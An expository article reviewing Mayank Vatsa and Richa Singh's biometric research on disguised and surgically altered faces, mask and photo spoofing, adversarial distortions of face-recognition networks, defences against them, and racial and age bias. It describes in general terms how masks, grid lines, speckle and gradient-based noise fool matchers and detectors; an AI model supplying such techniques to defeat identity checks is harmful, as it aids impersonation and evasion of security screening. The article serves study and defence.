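# Mayank Vatsa's research on trustworthy and dependable biometric AI

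## Plastic surgery, disguise and masks, 2009 to 2019

Mayank Vatsa is a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur who works on biometrics, the automatic recognition of people from faces, fingerprints, eyes and other bodily traits. Vatsa took a master's degree and a doctorate at West Virginia University, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Mayank Vatsa*. The group's papers from 2014 to 2019 came from IIIT Delhi, a separate institute. By 2020, Vatsa and the computer scientist Richa Singh, Vatsa's closest collaborator, also gave IIT Jodhpur as their address. Their work is hard to separate. Singh co-wrote all twenty papers in one run of entries from 2015 and 2016 in the publication list on IIT Jodhpur's *Mayank Vatsa*.

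Early research on face recognition dealt mostly with pose, lighting and expression, and by 2014 the best programs coped well with modest variation in all three, as Dhamecha, Singh and colleagues (2014) note in *Recognizing Disguised Faces*. Vatsa, Singh and their students turned to faces changed by surgery, a false beard or a rubber mask. A program has to cope both with people who want to deceive it and with people who have just put on sunglasses.

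### How face verification works

Face verification means deciding whether two face images show the same person. A program finds the face in each image, crops it and usually brings it to a standard position. A neural network then turns each crop into a feature vector, a list of numbers that should come out similar for two photographs of one person and different for two people. The two standard networks that Singh, Chawla and colleagues (2019) ran in *Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019* produce 2,048 and 256 numbers per face. The program compares the two vectors *a* and *b*, often by the cosine of the angle between them:

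$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The score *s* is close to 1 when the vectors point the same way. If it exceeds a threshold the operator has chosen, the program accepts the pair as a match.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of images of the same person and 10,000 pairs of different people. With the threshold at 0.40, 100 of the different-person pairs pass, so the false accept rate (FAR) is 1%. If 950 of the same-person pairs also pass, the genuine accept rate (GAR) is 95% at 1% FAR. An operator who can tolerate only ten false accepts raises the threshold to 0.55. The FAR drops to 0.1%, but perhaps only 800 same-person pairs now pass, for a GAR of 80%. Because the GAR can change this much with the same program and photographs, it is close to meaningless without its FAR.

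### Plastic surgery

Surgery on the nose, eyelids or jaw permanently changes a face, so photographs taken before and after it may match poorly even when nobody intends to deceive. In their overview *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) trace research on this problem to a preliminary study that Richa Singh, Vatsa and Afzel Noore published in 2009. The study established surgery as a problem that needed its own research. A year later the group and its collaborators released the first public database for studying it, with images of 900 people before and after surgery.

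In 2013, Himanshu Bhatt and colleagues, including Vatsa and Singh, used an evolutionary search to match faces piece by piece, which improved on the best earlier results. In 2015, Kohli, Yadav and Noore trained a program to detect whether a face had undergone surgery, with almost 98% accuracy, and then used both the altered and unaltered regions to match faces.

Most of a decade's research relied on that one collection, until the group's 2019 competition added before-and-after pairs for 250 more people. The 2020 overview cites only the competition's baselines, giving their result as around 50% of true pairs verified at 0.01% FAR. The two baselines, off-the-shelf networks with no additional training, reached 47.2% and 22.4%. The best competition entries reached 95.6%, or 239 of the 250 pairs. By 2019, surgery was no longer much of an obstacle for a well-trained network, at least on web photographs.

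### Disguise, and a comparison with people

The usual test for recognising disguised faces was the AR dataset of 1998, which has some 3,200 photographs of 126 people taken under controlled conditions. Its only disguises are sunglasses and scarves, so a program can do very well on it by learning to discount two known objects in two known places. Singh, Vatsa and Noore reached almost 95% accuracy on it in 2009, but that is little evidence of how well their program would recognise someone in a wig, a false moustache and a turban.

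In 2013 Tejas Dhamecha, Vatsa, Singh and a colleague released a harder collection of photographs of 75 people, taken in visible light and the thermal spectrum. Thermal cameras record heat, and a wig or false beard is rarely the same temperature as the skin around it. The volunteers chose their own disguises from a stock of wigs, beards, glasses, hats, veils and doctors' masks.

Dhamecha and colleagues then used the 681 visible-light images to compare people with machines. They showed 400 participants eight pairs of faces each, printed in grey and cropped to an oval to remove cues outside the face, and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Two groups of 100 came from the same university department as the people in the photographs, a third group of 100 came from a distant Indian city, and a fourth was of Chinese ethnicity. Participants who presumably knew the faces correctly matched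 more of the same-person pairs than strangers did, but wrongly matched different-person pairs about as often. Among strangers, a difference in ethnicity had no significant further effect.

The authors built a program around the idea that a covered part of the face is worse than useless for recognition. It works in three steps:

1. The program cuts each face into a grid of 25 patches and describes each patch by its brightness values and its texture. For texture it uses local binary patterns, codes that record which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it is.
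2. A classifier trained on hand-labelled patches decides which ones show face and which show an accessory.
3. The program compares only those patches that are clear in both images.

Recognition got worse when the method was set to discard 15% of the good patches. The method beat plain texture matching only when it kept 95% of them.

Even so, the program verified 17% of true pairs at a 1% false accept rate (FAR). A commercial system verified 16% to 20% as the FAR rose from about 0.2% to 5%. People verified more, but they also wrongly accepted 10% to 30% of the different-person pairs, which corresponds to a much looser threshold. At the same FAR, participants familiar with the faces did better than both programs, while participants who were strangers to the people pictured and of another ethnicity matched the new program.

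This study's evidence on human performance is weaker than its 400 participants suggest. *Surgical face masks impair human face matching performance* points out that each person judged only eight pairs, that the disguises were mixed together, and that the experimenters inferred familiarity from a shared department rather than measuring it. The machine result is firmer. Programs that seemed close to solving face matching with sunglasses and scarves failed on most pairs showing the same person once people could choose their own disguises.

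### The two Disguised Faces in the Wild competitions

The next step was to study disguised faces outside the laboratory. *Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 11,157 images of 1,000 people, almost all from the internet and mostly of celebrities. Each person has a plain frontal photograph and at least one disguised one. Most also have a second plain photograph and a set of "impersonators", different people who resemble the subject by design or by accident, which no earlier disguise dataset had included.

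Including impersonators let the organisers separate an attacker's two aims. In obfuscation, the attacker hides their identity, and a good system should still match the disguised person to the plain photograph. In impersonation, the attacker tries to pass as someone else, and the system should reject the look-alike. Twelve teams entered the 2018 competition. The 2019 competition had eleven entries and used a new set of 3,840 images of 600 people. The table gives the best GAR on each test, including the baselines.

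| Competition and FAR | Impersonation | Obfuscation | Plastic surgery | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, 1% | 96.8% | 90.7% | no test | 90.6% |
| 2018, 0.1% | 57.6% | 80.6% | no test | 79.3% |
| 2019, 0.1% | 74.4% | 98.9% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 2019, 0.01% | 51.2% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 93.6% |

In both years impersonators were the hardest group, but only at a strict threshold. At 1% FAR in 2018, impersonation was the easier of the two tests, because each true pair consisted of two undisguised photographs of the same person, which any decent network scores highly. The false pairs were look-alikes, and some of those scored high as well. Accepting only one look-alike pair in a thousand required a threshold so high that it also rejected 42% of the true pairs.

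This difficulty barely shows in the "all pairs" column, because only 7,431 of the 2019 test's 2,933,942 false pairs involved impersonators. The rest paired strangers, who are easy to tell apart. At 0.1% FAR a system may accept about 2,900 false pairs, so it could let through well over a third of the impersonators, the people an access gate most needs to stop, and still have an excellent overall score.

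GAR falls sharply at 0% FAR, a setting that allows no false matches and that some law enforcement applications require. The 2020 overview reports a GAR of less than 10% at this setting. The competition's own counts give an even lower rate for the top three teams. Their programs all missed the same 10,594 of 10,767 true pairs, so none of them can have accepted more than 1.6%. However, the threshold at 0% FAR depends on the single highest-scoring false pair out of nearly three million, so one close look-alike or mislabelled photograph could give an otherwise good program a very low GAR. The result is a fair warning to anyone who needs zero false matches, but a poor guide to ordinary performance.

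The 2019 results suggest that improving performance on obfuscation can worsen it on impersonation. No entry beat the untrained baseline on impersonation. A team from Imperial College London submitted several versions of one network, including one with an added penalty that draws images of the same person closer together. At 0.01% FAR, the penalty raised the obfuscation score from 91.4% to 94.4% but cut the impersonation score from 44.8% to 17.6%. Training a network to ignore disguise may also train it to ignore the small differences between two similar people. The impersonation test had only 250 true pairs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but the score also fell at 0.1% FAR.

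The order is reversed for human observers. *Deliberate disguise in face identification* reports that people who knew the models in the photographs were not fooled by impersonation, but were still less accurate when the models disguised themselves to hide their identity.

### Masks and other presentation attacks

In a presentation attack, or spoofing, the attacker holds up a photograph, plays a video on a screen or wears a mask to pass as someone else or avoid recognition. Better matching does not prevent this, because a good photograph of the right person contains the right face. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which printed photographs and replayed videos fooled matchers more than 90% of the time, with few exceptions, one of which was a program that also rejected many honest users. More accurate matchers seem, if anything,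 easier to spoof. Convincing masks are harder to make than convincing photographs. When researchers had custom silicone masks made for eight people, two commercial systems set to a false accept rate of 0.01% rejected the masks.

The usual defence is a separate detector that checks whether an image shows live skin. Many early detectors relied on texture, because paper and screens lose fine detail and a photographed screen often shows moiré, the rippling pattern that appears when two fine grids overlap. In 2016 Akshay Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa measured these texture differences with a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of brightness values occurs side by side. Smooth print and porous skin give different tables. Their detector first splits the image into coarse and fine detail with a wavelet transform, then computes the texture statistics and passes them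 to a classifier.

Some of these cues fail on silicone masks, which are three-dimensional and have no screen pattern. *More human than human* mentions dozens of criminal cases in which perpetrators wore hyper-realistic masks to change their apparent age, sex or race. In 2017 Ishan Manjani, Vatsa, Singh and colleagues assembled the first silicone mask database, a set of 130 YouTube videos of real faces and of people in masks. Their detector uses dictionary learning, in which it learns a set of basic visual patterns, the dictionary, and describes each image as a combination of them. That description becomes the input for another dictionary, and after several levels a classifier separates masks from skin.

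On familiar material, the new detector's error rate was 6% lower than that of the best rival. In open-set testing, where the test databases or kinds of attack are absent from the training data, its advantage was at least 17%, according to Singh and colleagues' 2020 overview. The detector therefore generalised better than its rivals, but these relative figures don't establish whether it was good enough to use.

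In a second mask study from 2017, Agarwal and colleagues filmed latex and hard resin masks in visible light, near infra-red and thermal. The attack videos lowered the performance of a commercial face matcher. Existing texture methods detected the masks best in thermal video, probably because latex blocks or blurs the heat pattern of the face beneath. They did worst in near infra-red, which many night-time cameras use. The most effective method was again wavelets combined with the co-occurrence matrix.

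Open-set testing became the main difficulty because real faces form a fairly bounded set, while anyone can invent a new attack. Dhamecha and colleagues had met the same imbalance in 2014, when they found uncovered skin easy to model and the range of possible accessories impossible to sample. A detector trained on printed photographs may learn to look for the texture of paper and then accept a silicone mask as a real face. The 2020 overview acknowledges that a defence can work perfectly on previously seen databases and attacks but fail on new ones. High scores on a single database, which are common in this literature, therefore predict little about performance against new attacks.

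### Where detection stands now

The matchers of 2014 and 2017 are long obsolete, and so are most of the detectors, so a recent test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more useful than these figures. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) covers 82 detectors from 45 developers. Each was set to raise false alarms on 1% of genuine images, and NIST counted the attacks it missed. Silicone masks, the hard case of 2017, had become one of the attacks that detectors handled better. When the detectors looked for impersonation, the best one missed none of 207 images of flexible silicone masks, and four detectors missed no printed or replayed photographs.

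Detectors still missed other attacks. NIST withheld the names of several attack types, and on one of them the best detector for each task missed 13% of attempts to impersonate someone and 62% of attempts to hide one's identity. Every attack was already publicly known, so developers could have prepared for it, and a new attack might succeed more often. The test also left out detectors with special hardware and attacks that bypass the camera by feeding a digital image into the system.

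The US Department of Homeland Security has since run a broader trial, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, which included six "active" detectors, which ask the user to do something, and twelve "passive" ones. The best active detector let no attack through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Only one passive detector met all the department's thresholds, according to Paravision (2026), the company that makes it. Performance varied widely, and spoof detection is far behind face matching, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Picking a detector at random is risky, since in the department's previous test one product failed on 88% of screen and printout attacks while the median product failed on 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding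 the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

Look-alikes remain a weak point too. The rally tested systems on random pairs of different people and on pairs with similar demographics, a milder test than deliberate impersonation. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system made about eleven times as many false matches on the similar pairs. One system, also from Paravision, kept its false match rate on the similar pairs below 0.01%.

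## Adversarial attacks on deep face recognition, 2016 to 2020

From 2016 the group studied attackers who alter the image file, as well as those who use masks and disguises to change the face before it is photographed. An attacker who alters the file must also get it into the system, for instance by submitting an edited photograph for a passport.

The early work dealt with ordinary photo editing. In 2016 Bharati, Singh, Vatsa and Bowyer found that retouching of the kind common in fashion photos lowered a commercial system's matching accuracy by up to 25%, according to Singh and colleagues' 2020 overview. A year later Agarwal and colleagues used Snapchat to make face-swap videos of 129 people, and both a commercial matcher and the iPhone's face unlock were vulnerable to them. *Evading Face Recognition via Partial Tampering of Faces* (Majumdar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) tested smaller edits,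 which blended two people's faces or replaced one part of a face with the same part of someone else's. Changes to the eyes were among the most damaging, and the two networks tested each lost at least 30%. Because the overview gives no false accept rate (FAR) for any of these results, they show that editing matters but not how much.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a digital image, often slight, that makes a model produce a wrong output. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that a tiny amount of carefully chosen noise can do this to an image-recognition network. Attackers usually find the noise using the network's gradients, which measure how its output would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Small changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output, while a person still sees the same picture.

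### Five simple distortions

An attacker may not need a sophisticated method. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) tested four deep networks (OpenFace, VGG-Face, LightCNN and L-CSSE) and one commercial matcher that did not use deep learning. They used frontal photographs from two public collections, PaSC (4,688 images of 293 people) and MEDS (858 images of 518 people). They ran each system as supplied, first on the original images and then again after distorting a random half of them.

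Two of their five distortions can be applied to any image. One draws a few thin black lines across it, and the other adds speckle by flipping the high-order bits of some pixels. The other three black out part of the face. The table gives the percentage genuine accept rate (GAR) on PaSC at a 1% false accept rate (FAR).

| Distortion | Commercial matcher | OpenFace | VGG-Face | LightCNN | L-CSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
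| None (clean images) | 40.3 | 39.4 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| Grid lines | 24.3 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| Speckle | 19.1 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 29.5 | 36.9 |
| Forehead and brows covered | 13.0 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Eyes covered | 0 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| Beard area covered | 6.2 | 22.6 | 24.0 | 38.1 | 39.8 |

The clean score for VGG-Face is uncertain. The authors say in their text that grid lines lowered its score on PaSC by 28.1 points, but their table implies 51.1. An extended version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* (Goswami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), gives the clean score as 31.2% in one table and 54.3% in another. The lower figure would fit the 28-point loss. With either baseline, a few black lines eliminated about nine-tenths or more of VGG-Face's true matches.

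Goswami and colleagues concluded that distortion harms deep networks more than it harms the commercial matcher, except when something covers part of the face. The best evidence is OpenFace, which performed as well as the commercial matcher on clean PaSC images but fell much further under grid lines and speckle. L-CSSE was an exception, losing 30% of its clean GAR to grid lines and 40% to speckle, while the commercial matcher lost 40% and 53%. They attributed this to L-CSSE being a type of autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, because they expect such networks to handle noise better.

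On MEDS, every network beat the commercial matcher under every distortion. That matcher accepted only 24.1% of true pairs on clean MEDS images, so its accuracy had little room to fall, and one weak product can't represent all systems without deep learning. The results support the narrower claim that some popular networks were extremely fragile and others much less so.

Part of the collapse also comes from how the test works. With a random half of the images distorted, about a quarter of the true pairs are still two clean photographs. At its original threshold, VGG-Face would have accepted 54.3% of those, enough for a GAR of more than 13%. It scored 3.2%, so the threshold needed for 1% FAR must have risen. That happens when pairs of different people score higher, presumably because similar black lines make two faces look alike to the network. The same effect probably explains the commercial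 matcher's 0% with covered eyes. The operator of a real system sets the threshold beforehand, so some of this damage would show up as strangers wrongly accepted.

It is also debatable whether black lines and bars are attacks. Any person checking the image would notice them, and a standard face detector missed about 40% of the distorted faces, so many systems would have rejected those images before trying to match them. The 2019 version describes the visible distortions partly as models of everyday problems, such as an old laminated passport photograph or a newly grown beard. The experiment is a convincing test of robustness to damaged images, but as a simulation of an intruder it applies mainly to systems that nobody supervises.

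The group also tested nearly invisible perturbations. DeepFool, an existing method that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's answer, cut VGG-Face's GAR on PaSC from 54.3% to 28.6%, a smaller drop than grid lines caused. On the sharper MEDS images, GAR barely changed (78.4% before, 78.8% after). Perturbations did more harm when Goswami and colleagues shrank the MEDS images, which suggests that image quality gives some protection. But they had computed the perturbations on ImageNet, a general image collection, rather than on faces. An attacker who tailored the noise to faces might do better, so the MEDS result is only weak evidence that VGG-Face can resist such attacks on sharp images.

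### A detector that watches the layers

A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new set of numbers. If the network assigns the wrong identity to a distorted image, the image's numbers must have departed from the usual pattern in at least one layer. The group's detector looks for that departure.

First, the authors passed 40,000 clean face photographs from a third collection, Multi-PIE, through the network and averaged the responses at each layer. For a new image *I*, the detector then measures how far each layer's response lies from that average. It uses the Canberra distance:

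$$\Psi_i(I,\mu)=\sum_{z=1}^{\lambda_i}\frac{|\phi_i(I)_z-\mu_{i,z}|}{|\phi_i(I)_z|+|\mu_{i,z}|}$$

Here $\phi_i(I)_z$ is the *z*-th number in the response of layer *i*, $\mu_{i,z}$ is its average over the clean photographs, and $\lambda_i$ is how many numbers the layer produces. The division makes the measure sensitive to changes in weak responses. A response of 1 where the average is 3 adds 0.5 to the distance, while a response of 101 where the average is 103 adds only about 0.01. On MEDS, detection was at least 4.6% more accurate with the Canberra distance than with any of the three more common measures tested.

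VGG-Face has 20 intermediate layers, so each image yields 20 distances. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples by the widest possible gap, learns to distinguish clean from distorted images using these distances. Its training set contained 10,000 clean and 10,000 distorted Multi-PIE images, with the distorted images split equally among the five distortions. The test images came from PaSC and MEDS.

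The detector built on VGG-Face was at least 99.7% accurate for every distortion on PaSC, and 84% to 87% accurate on MEDS. The version built on LightCNN, which has only 13 intermediate layers, mostly scored between 82% and 93%, with a low of 68.4% for grid lines on MEDS. Two existing detectors scored between 62% and 88%. Half the test images were distorted, so guessing would give 50%.

These accuracies were measured at the threshold where the detector misses distorted images at the same rate as it flags clean ones. At 85% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about one clean photograph in seven, far too many for a busy border gate. Unusually bright or dark photographs caused many of the false alarms. Still, the results supported the central idea, since the distance at one well-chosen layer gave an average accuracy of 95.8% on PaSC and 79.3% on MEDS.

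Other researchers have built detectors on the same principle. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes one that measures an image's distance from the centre of each class at successive layers and classifies the resulting path through the network.

### Repair by selective dropout

A system that rejects every flagged image also turns away honest users with poor photographs. The group therefore tried to recognise the flagged faces anyway. Each layer contains many filters, small pattern detectors, and the authors noticed that some of them responded mainly to the distortion. To find these, they fed the network clean and distorted versions of the same images and added up how much each filter's response changed:

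$$\epsilon_{ij}=\sum_{k}\|\phi_{ij}(I_k)-\phi_{ij}(I'_k)\|$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the response of filter *j* in layer *i*, $I_k$ is a distorted image and $I'_k$ its clean original. They picked the layers with the highest totals and switched off the most affected filters in each, a step they call selective dropout. They also smoothed the image with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The repaired network processes only the images that the detector flags.

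The table gives GAR at 1% FAR, in per cent, and the share of the lost GAR that the repair restored.

| Network and photographs | Clean | Distorted | Repaired | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN, MEDS | 89.3 | 41.6 | 61.3 | 41% |
| LightCNN, PaSC | 60.5 | 25.9 | 36.2 | 30% |
| VGG-Face, PaSC | 54.3 | 14.6 | 24.8 | 26% |
| VGG-Face, MEDS | 78.4 | 30.5 | 40.6 | 21% |

So the repair helped every time but left most of the damage in place. It did better on MBGC, a larger collection that the group added in 2019, where it recovered 70% to 94% of the loss. Distortion had lowered the networks' performance there by only 8 to 13 points, so there was less to repair.

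The 2019 version also reports results for each part of the repair separately. On PaSC and MEDS, the median filter alone, a standard tool that needs no knowledge of the network, produced between a quarter and just over half of the total gain. Selective dropout alone did somewhat better, and the combination did best. The results are sensitive to how many network filters are switched off. With VGG-Face on PaSC, switching off 5% of the filters in three layers gave a GAR of 24.8%, but switching off 10% gave 19.3%, no better than the median filter alone.

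The repair barely worked against DeepFool. On PaSC, it raised VGG-Face's GAR from 28.6% to 28.8%, or to 29.1% with a different way of scoring the filters, compared with 54.3% on clean images. Removing filters that react to black lines and speckle is a reasonable defense against those distortions, but there is little sign here that it works against adversarial perturbations in general.

### Attackers who know the defence

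The 2018 detector was trained on examples of every distortion in its test. In 2019 the group left one kind of attack out of training and tested on that kind alone. Accuracy fell to between 50.6% and 63.6% on PaSC and MEDS, not much better than chance. The group had already met this open-set problem with masks. The two rival detectors scored between 32% and 47%, worse than chance, so beating them by a wide margin is weak evidence for Goswami and colleagues' conclusion that their detector generalises better.

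An attacker who has studied the defence is harder still to stop. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed how to get round published defences that had seemed to work, and warned that such defences gave a false sense of security. Their objection applies to a detector that compares layer responses with an average, because an attacker who knows how it works can search for an image that fools the matcher and also keeps the responses close to normal. Good results against attacks designed without the detector in mind don't show how hard that search would be.

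The 2019 version adds two more attacks that exploit the network's structure, but it does not answer the objection, because all its attacks target the face matcher and none is designed to evade the detector as well. *Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Face Recognition* does not cite the paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Singh and colleagues cite that paper in their 2020 overview, where they call for robust defences, but they report no test against an informed attacker.

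In 2019, Agarwal, Sehwag, Vatsa and Singh showed that detectors of fake faces can themselves be attacked. They trained a network to shift the features of fake faces towards those of real ones, which fooled detectors designed to catch photographs and masks. The attack required tampering with the detector's feature extraction, which is more access than most intruders have.

Simple distortions were still a problem for face recognition in 2025. In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) gave competitors training images with ten kinds of attack, then tested their entries on a hidden set. The hidden attacks included grid lines and speckle in the most significant bits, both of which Goswami and colleagues had used in 2018.

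Recognition systems did badly against both grid lines and speckle. Against the winning entry, which blurred each image slightly before matching, grid lines prevented a true match 71% of the time and speckle 82% of the time, compared with 14% and 41% for the two gradient-based attacks. Speckle almost always defeated both entries from the second-placed team, even though that team used a separate network to clean up the images first. One team had trained its network on adversarial examples, a widely studied defence, but its system was too inaccurate on clean faces to show much about how well the method works.

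The best-ranked detector missed 0.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean images, although three of the four hidden attacks were absent from the training data. Grid lines were again the hardest to detect. These results look far better than the group's near-chance scores on unfamiliar attacks in 2019, but the comparison is rough because the test images were different and of good quality. The challenge was also small, with at most five published entries per track, and its results can't show how commercial systems would have done.

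It also leaves open the objection of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. Tremoço and colleagues built their gradient-based attacks on a stand-in network, without knowing anything about the entries. This is realistic for an outsider attacking a closed commercial system, but an insider, or anyone attacking a system built on a published defence, would know more.

### Protecting the network itself

Two students whom Vatsa and Richa Singh supervised, Akhil Goel and Anirudh Singh, worked on a project that began with SmartBox, a toolbox for face recognition (Goel and Singh, 2019). SmartBox collects methods for creating, detecting and repairing adversarial images, so that researchers can compare defences under the same conditions. The project ended with a design for a different kind of protection based on blockchain, the linked chain of records behind Bitcoin.

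That design guards against someone who alters the network instead of the photograph. Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *DeepRing*, used cryptography to secure a network's learned parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and devised an attack on those parameters to show why they need protection. Goel, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Securing CNN Model and Biometric Template using Blockchain*, extended the idea to templates, the stored feature vectors of enrolled people. Each layer of the network becomes a block with its own hash, a short code that a cryptographic function $\Phi$ computes from the layer's parameters and the previous block's hash:

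$$\text{HASH}_i=\Phi(\text{HASH}_{i-1},\ \text{params}_i)$$

Changing one layer changes its hash and every later hash. The operator can find the altered layer by looking for the first hash that no longer matches the record. The templates are stored in a tree of hashes that works in a similar way.

To test the system, the researchers added random noise to the stored templates. On Multi-PIE, an ordinary system's accuracy at identifying people fell from 90.79% to 3.44%, while the protected system's stayed at 90.79%. On MEDS, the ordinary system's accuracy fell from 70.37% to zero, while the protected system's again did not change. The protected system kept its accuracy because it detects an altered template and restores the correct one. This works as long as an intruder can't also reach the saved copy and the recorded hashes.

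Singh and colleagues' claim that the protected network is resilient to "any kind of tampering" is too broad. The hashes cover the parameters and the templates, and encryption makes it harder to intercept data between layers. Neither checks whether the input photograph is genuine, so an intact copy of VGG-Face will misread an image with black lines or adversarial noise as before.

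## Bias and the "trustworthy AI" agenda, 2019 to 2022

Face recognition can also fail people without any attack, sometimes because its training photographs included few faces like theirs. The group took up this problem in 2019, starting from own-race bias, a well-known psychological tendency for people to recognise faces of their own race more easily than others. In *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019) asked whether a neural network has a similar bias towards the race in its training photographs.

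### Training on one race

Nagpal and colleagues ran 36 experiments on four networks, 24 on race and 12 on age. They trained the smallest network, LightCNN-9, from scratch on faces of one race at a time. The other three had already been trained on ten million or more photographs. They call the white and Black groups "Caucasoid" and "Congoid", terms from an outdated classification. The table gives the genuine accept rate (GAR) at a 1% false accept rate (FAR), in per cent.

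| Network | Test photographs | White faces | Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN-9, trained on white faces | Controlled | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| LightCNN-9, trained on Black faces | Controlled | 28.9 | 84.3 |
| LightCNN-29, pre-trained | Controlled | 96.5 | 78.1 |
| SENet50, pre-trained | Controlled | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | Controlled | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| LightCNN-29, pre-trained | Web | 82.1 | 58.2 |
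| SENet50, pre-trained | Web | 90.4 | 76.4 |
| ResNet50, pre-trained | Web | 90.6 | 77.3 |

Training on the other race lowered the small network's performance by 50 percentage points on both kinds of face. The two strongest networks almost closed the gap on controlled photographs, but they still did 13 to 14 points worse on Black faces in web photographs.

The small network's result is confounded because each race came from a different collection. The white faces were from Multi-PIE (44,000 images of 336 people) and the Black faces from MORPH (52,000 images of 10,409 people). A network trained on one collection may do badly on the other because the cameras or lighting differ, regardless of race. Training used 70% of the people in each collection, so the network trained on white faces learned from about 235 people with some 130 photographs each, and the one trained on Black faces learned from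 about 7,300 people with about five each.

The authors responded by testing both versions on a third collection, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which also supplied the web photographs in the table. On RFW's white faces, the network trained on Black faces did about 22% worse than the one trained on white faces. The authors concluded that race, not the dataset, caused the drop.

The reply is good, but it supports a smaller effect. On Multi-PIE, the same swap had reduced the GAR by 64% in relative terms. If the 22% is also a relative loss, as the wording suggests, only about a third of the original drop remained on RFW. The paper also gives no figure for RFW's Black faces, saying only that the trend was similar, so it remains possible that training on Multi-PIE simply prepares a network better for web photographs of people of any race. In the paper's favour, the network trained on Black faces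 still did worse on white faces despite training on about thirty times as many people, which normally helps a network generalise. Some own-race bias is likely, but much less than the headline figures suggest.

The web results for the large networks have a different weakness. Robinson, Livitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Face Recognition* that RFW takes its faces from MS-Celeb-1M. All three large networks were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so their training data may have included some of the test faces. This would inflate their scores, but the effect on the gap is unknown.

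Comparing groups by GAR at a fixed FAR also hides part of the problem. Measuring each group at 1% FAR in effect gives each its own threshold, but a real system usually has one threshold for everybody. Robinson and colleagues built a dataset of 800 people from a single source, with 100 in each of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity. At one common threshold, false accept rates differed between groups by a factor of about two. Using separate thresholds almost eliminated the difference without changing the network.

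Not every product has gaps this large. For the best commercial systems in NIST's face recognition tests, results on mugshots of Black and white men and women differed by less than 1%, according to Jain, Deb and Engelsma (2021), in *Biometrics*. All 106 algorithms in those tests still showed some difference by sex, race or age.

*Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis* (Singh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the group, cites evidence that balanced training data would not fix the problem. Gwilliam and colleagues found less bias after training on one particular racial group than after training on a balanced mixture.

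### What activation maps can prove

Nagpal and colleagues also wanted to know which parts of the face each network relied on, and this is where the group's work on fairness met its interest in explainability. They used class activation maps, which show where in an image a network finds support for one of its possible answers. During training, each person is a class. The last set of filters responds to different positions in the image, and the network gives each filter a weight for each person. The map for person *c* adds up the weighted responses at every position:

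$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the response of filter *k* at that position, and $w_{c,k}$ is its weight for person *c*. High values mark the regions that raised the network's score for that person.

The maps highlighted the eyes and the outline of the face for the network trained on white faces, and the nose, lips, cheekbones and chin for the network trained on Black faces. The researchers conclude that networks behave much as people do, comparing the result with psychological studies in which white participants described white faces by eye colour and hair, while Black participants gave more weight to other features.

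The maps do not fully support that conclusion. A bright patch over the eyes could mean that the network used iris colour, the shape of the lids or the way light fell on the brow. The parallel with people is also loose, since one of the cited studies found that Black participants used the eyes as well as the lips. The confound affects the maps too, because each network learned from a different collection and the check on RFW compared only scores, not maps. Different lighting in Multi-PIE and MORPH could have produced different maps even if everyone in both had been of the same race.

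Class activation maps are also limited for face verification because they show why a network picked one person from its training set, whereas a deployed matcher compares two feature vectors, often of people who were not in its training data. Jain and colleagues consider such methods better suited to spoof detectors, which do choose between classes. They say that showing which part of a face makes two photographs score as similar is still an unsolved problem.

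*Unravelling the Effect of Image Distortions for Biased Prediction of Pre-trained Face Recognition Models* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2021) reports a more direct test, which covered parts of the face and measured how much worse four pre-trained networks performed. Covering the nose hurt three of them more on Black faces than on white ones. With the nose covered, ArcFace verified 80.8% of true pairs of Black faces and 90.5% of white ones. This fits the 2019 maps. But covering the eyes also left all four networks doing worse on Black faces, though only slightly in some cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that eyes matter mainly for white faces. The networks had trained on mixed collections, so the test doesn't refute the maps, but it supports them only partially.

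### Children's faces

The gap was larger in the age experiments. ResNet50 and SENet50 verified 81% to 83% of true pairs for people aged 15 to 32 and about 76% to 78% for those over 32, but less than 45% for children up to 14. LightCNN-29 verified only 30.5% for children.

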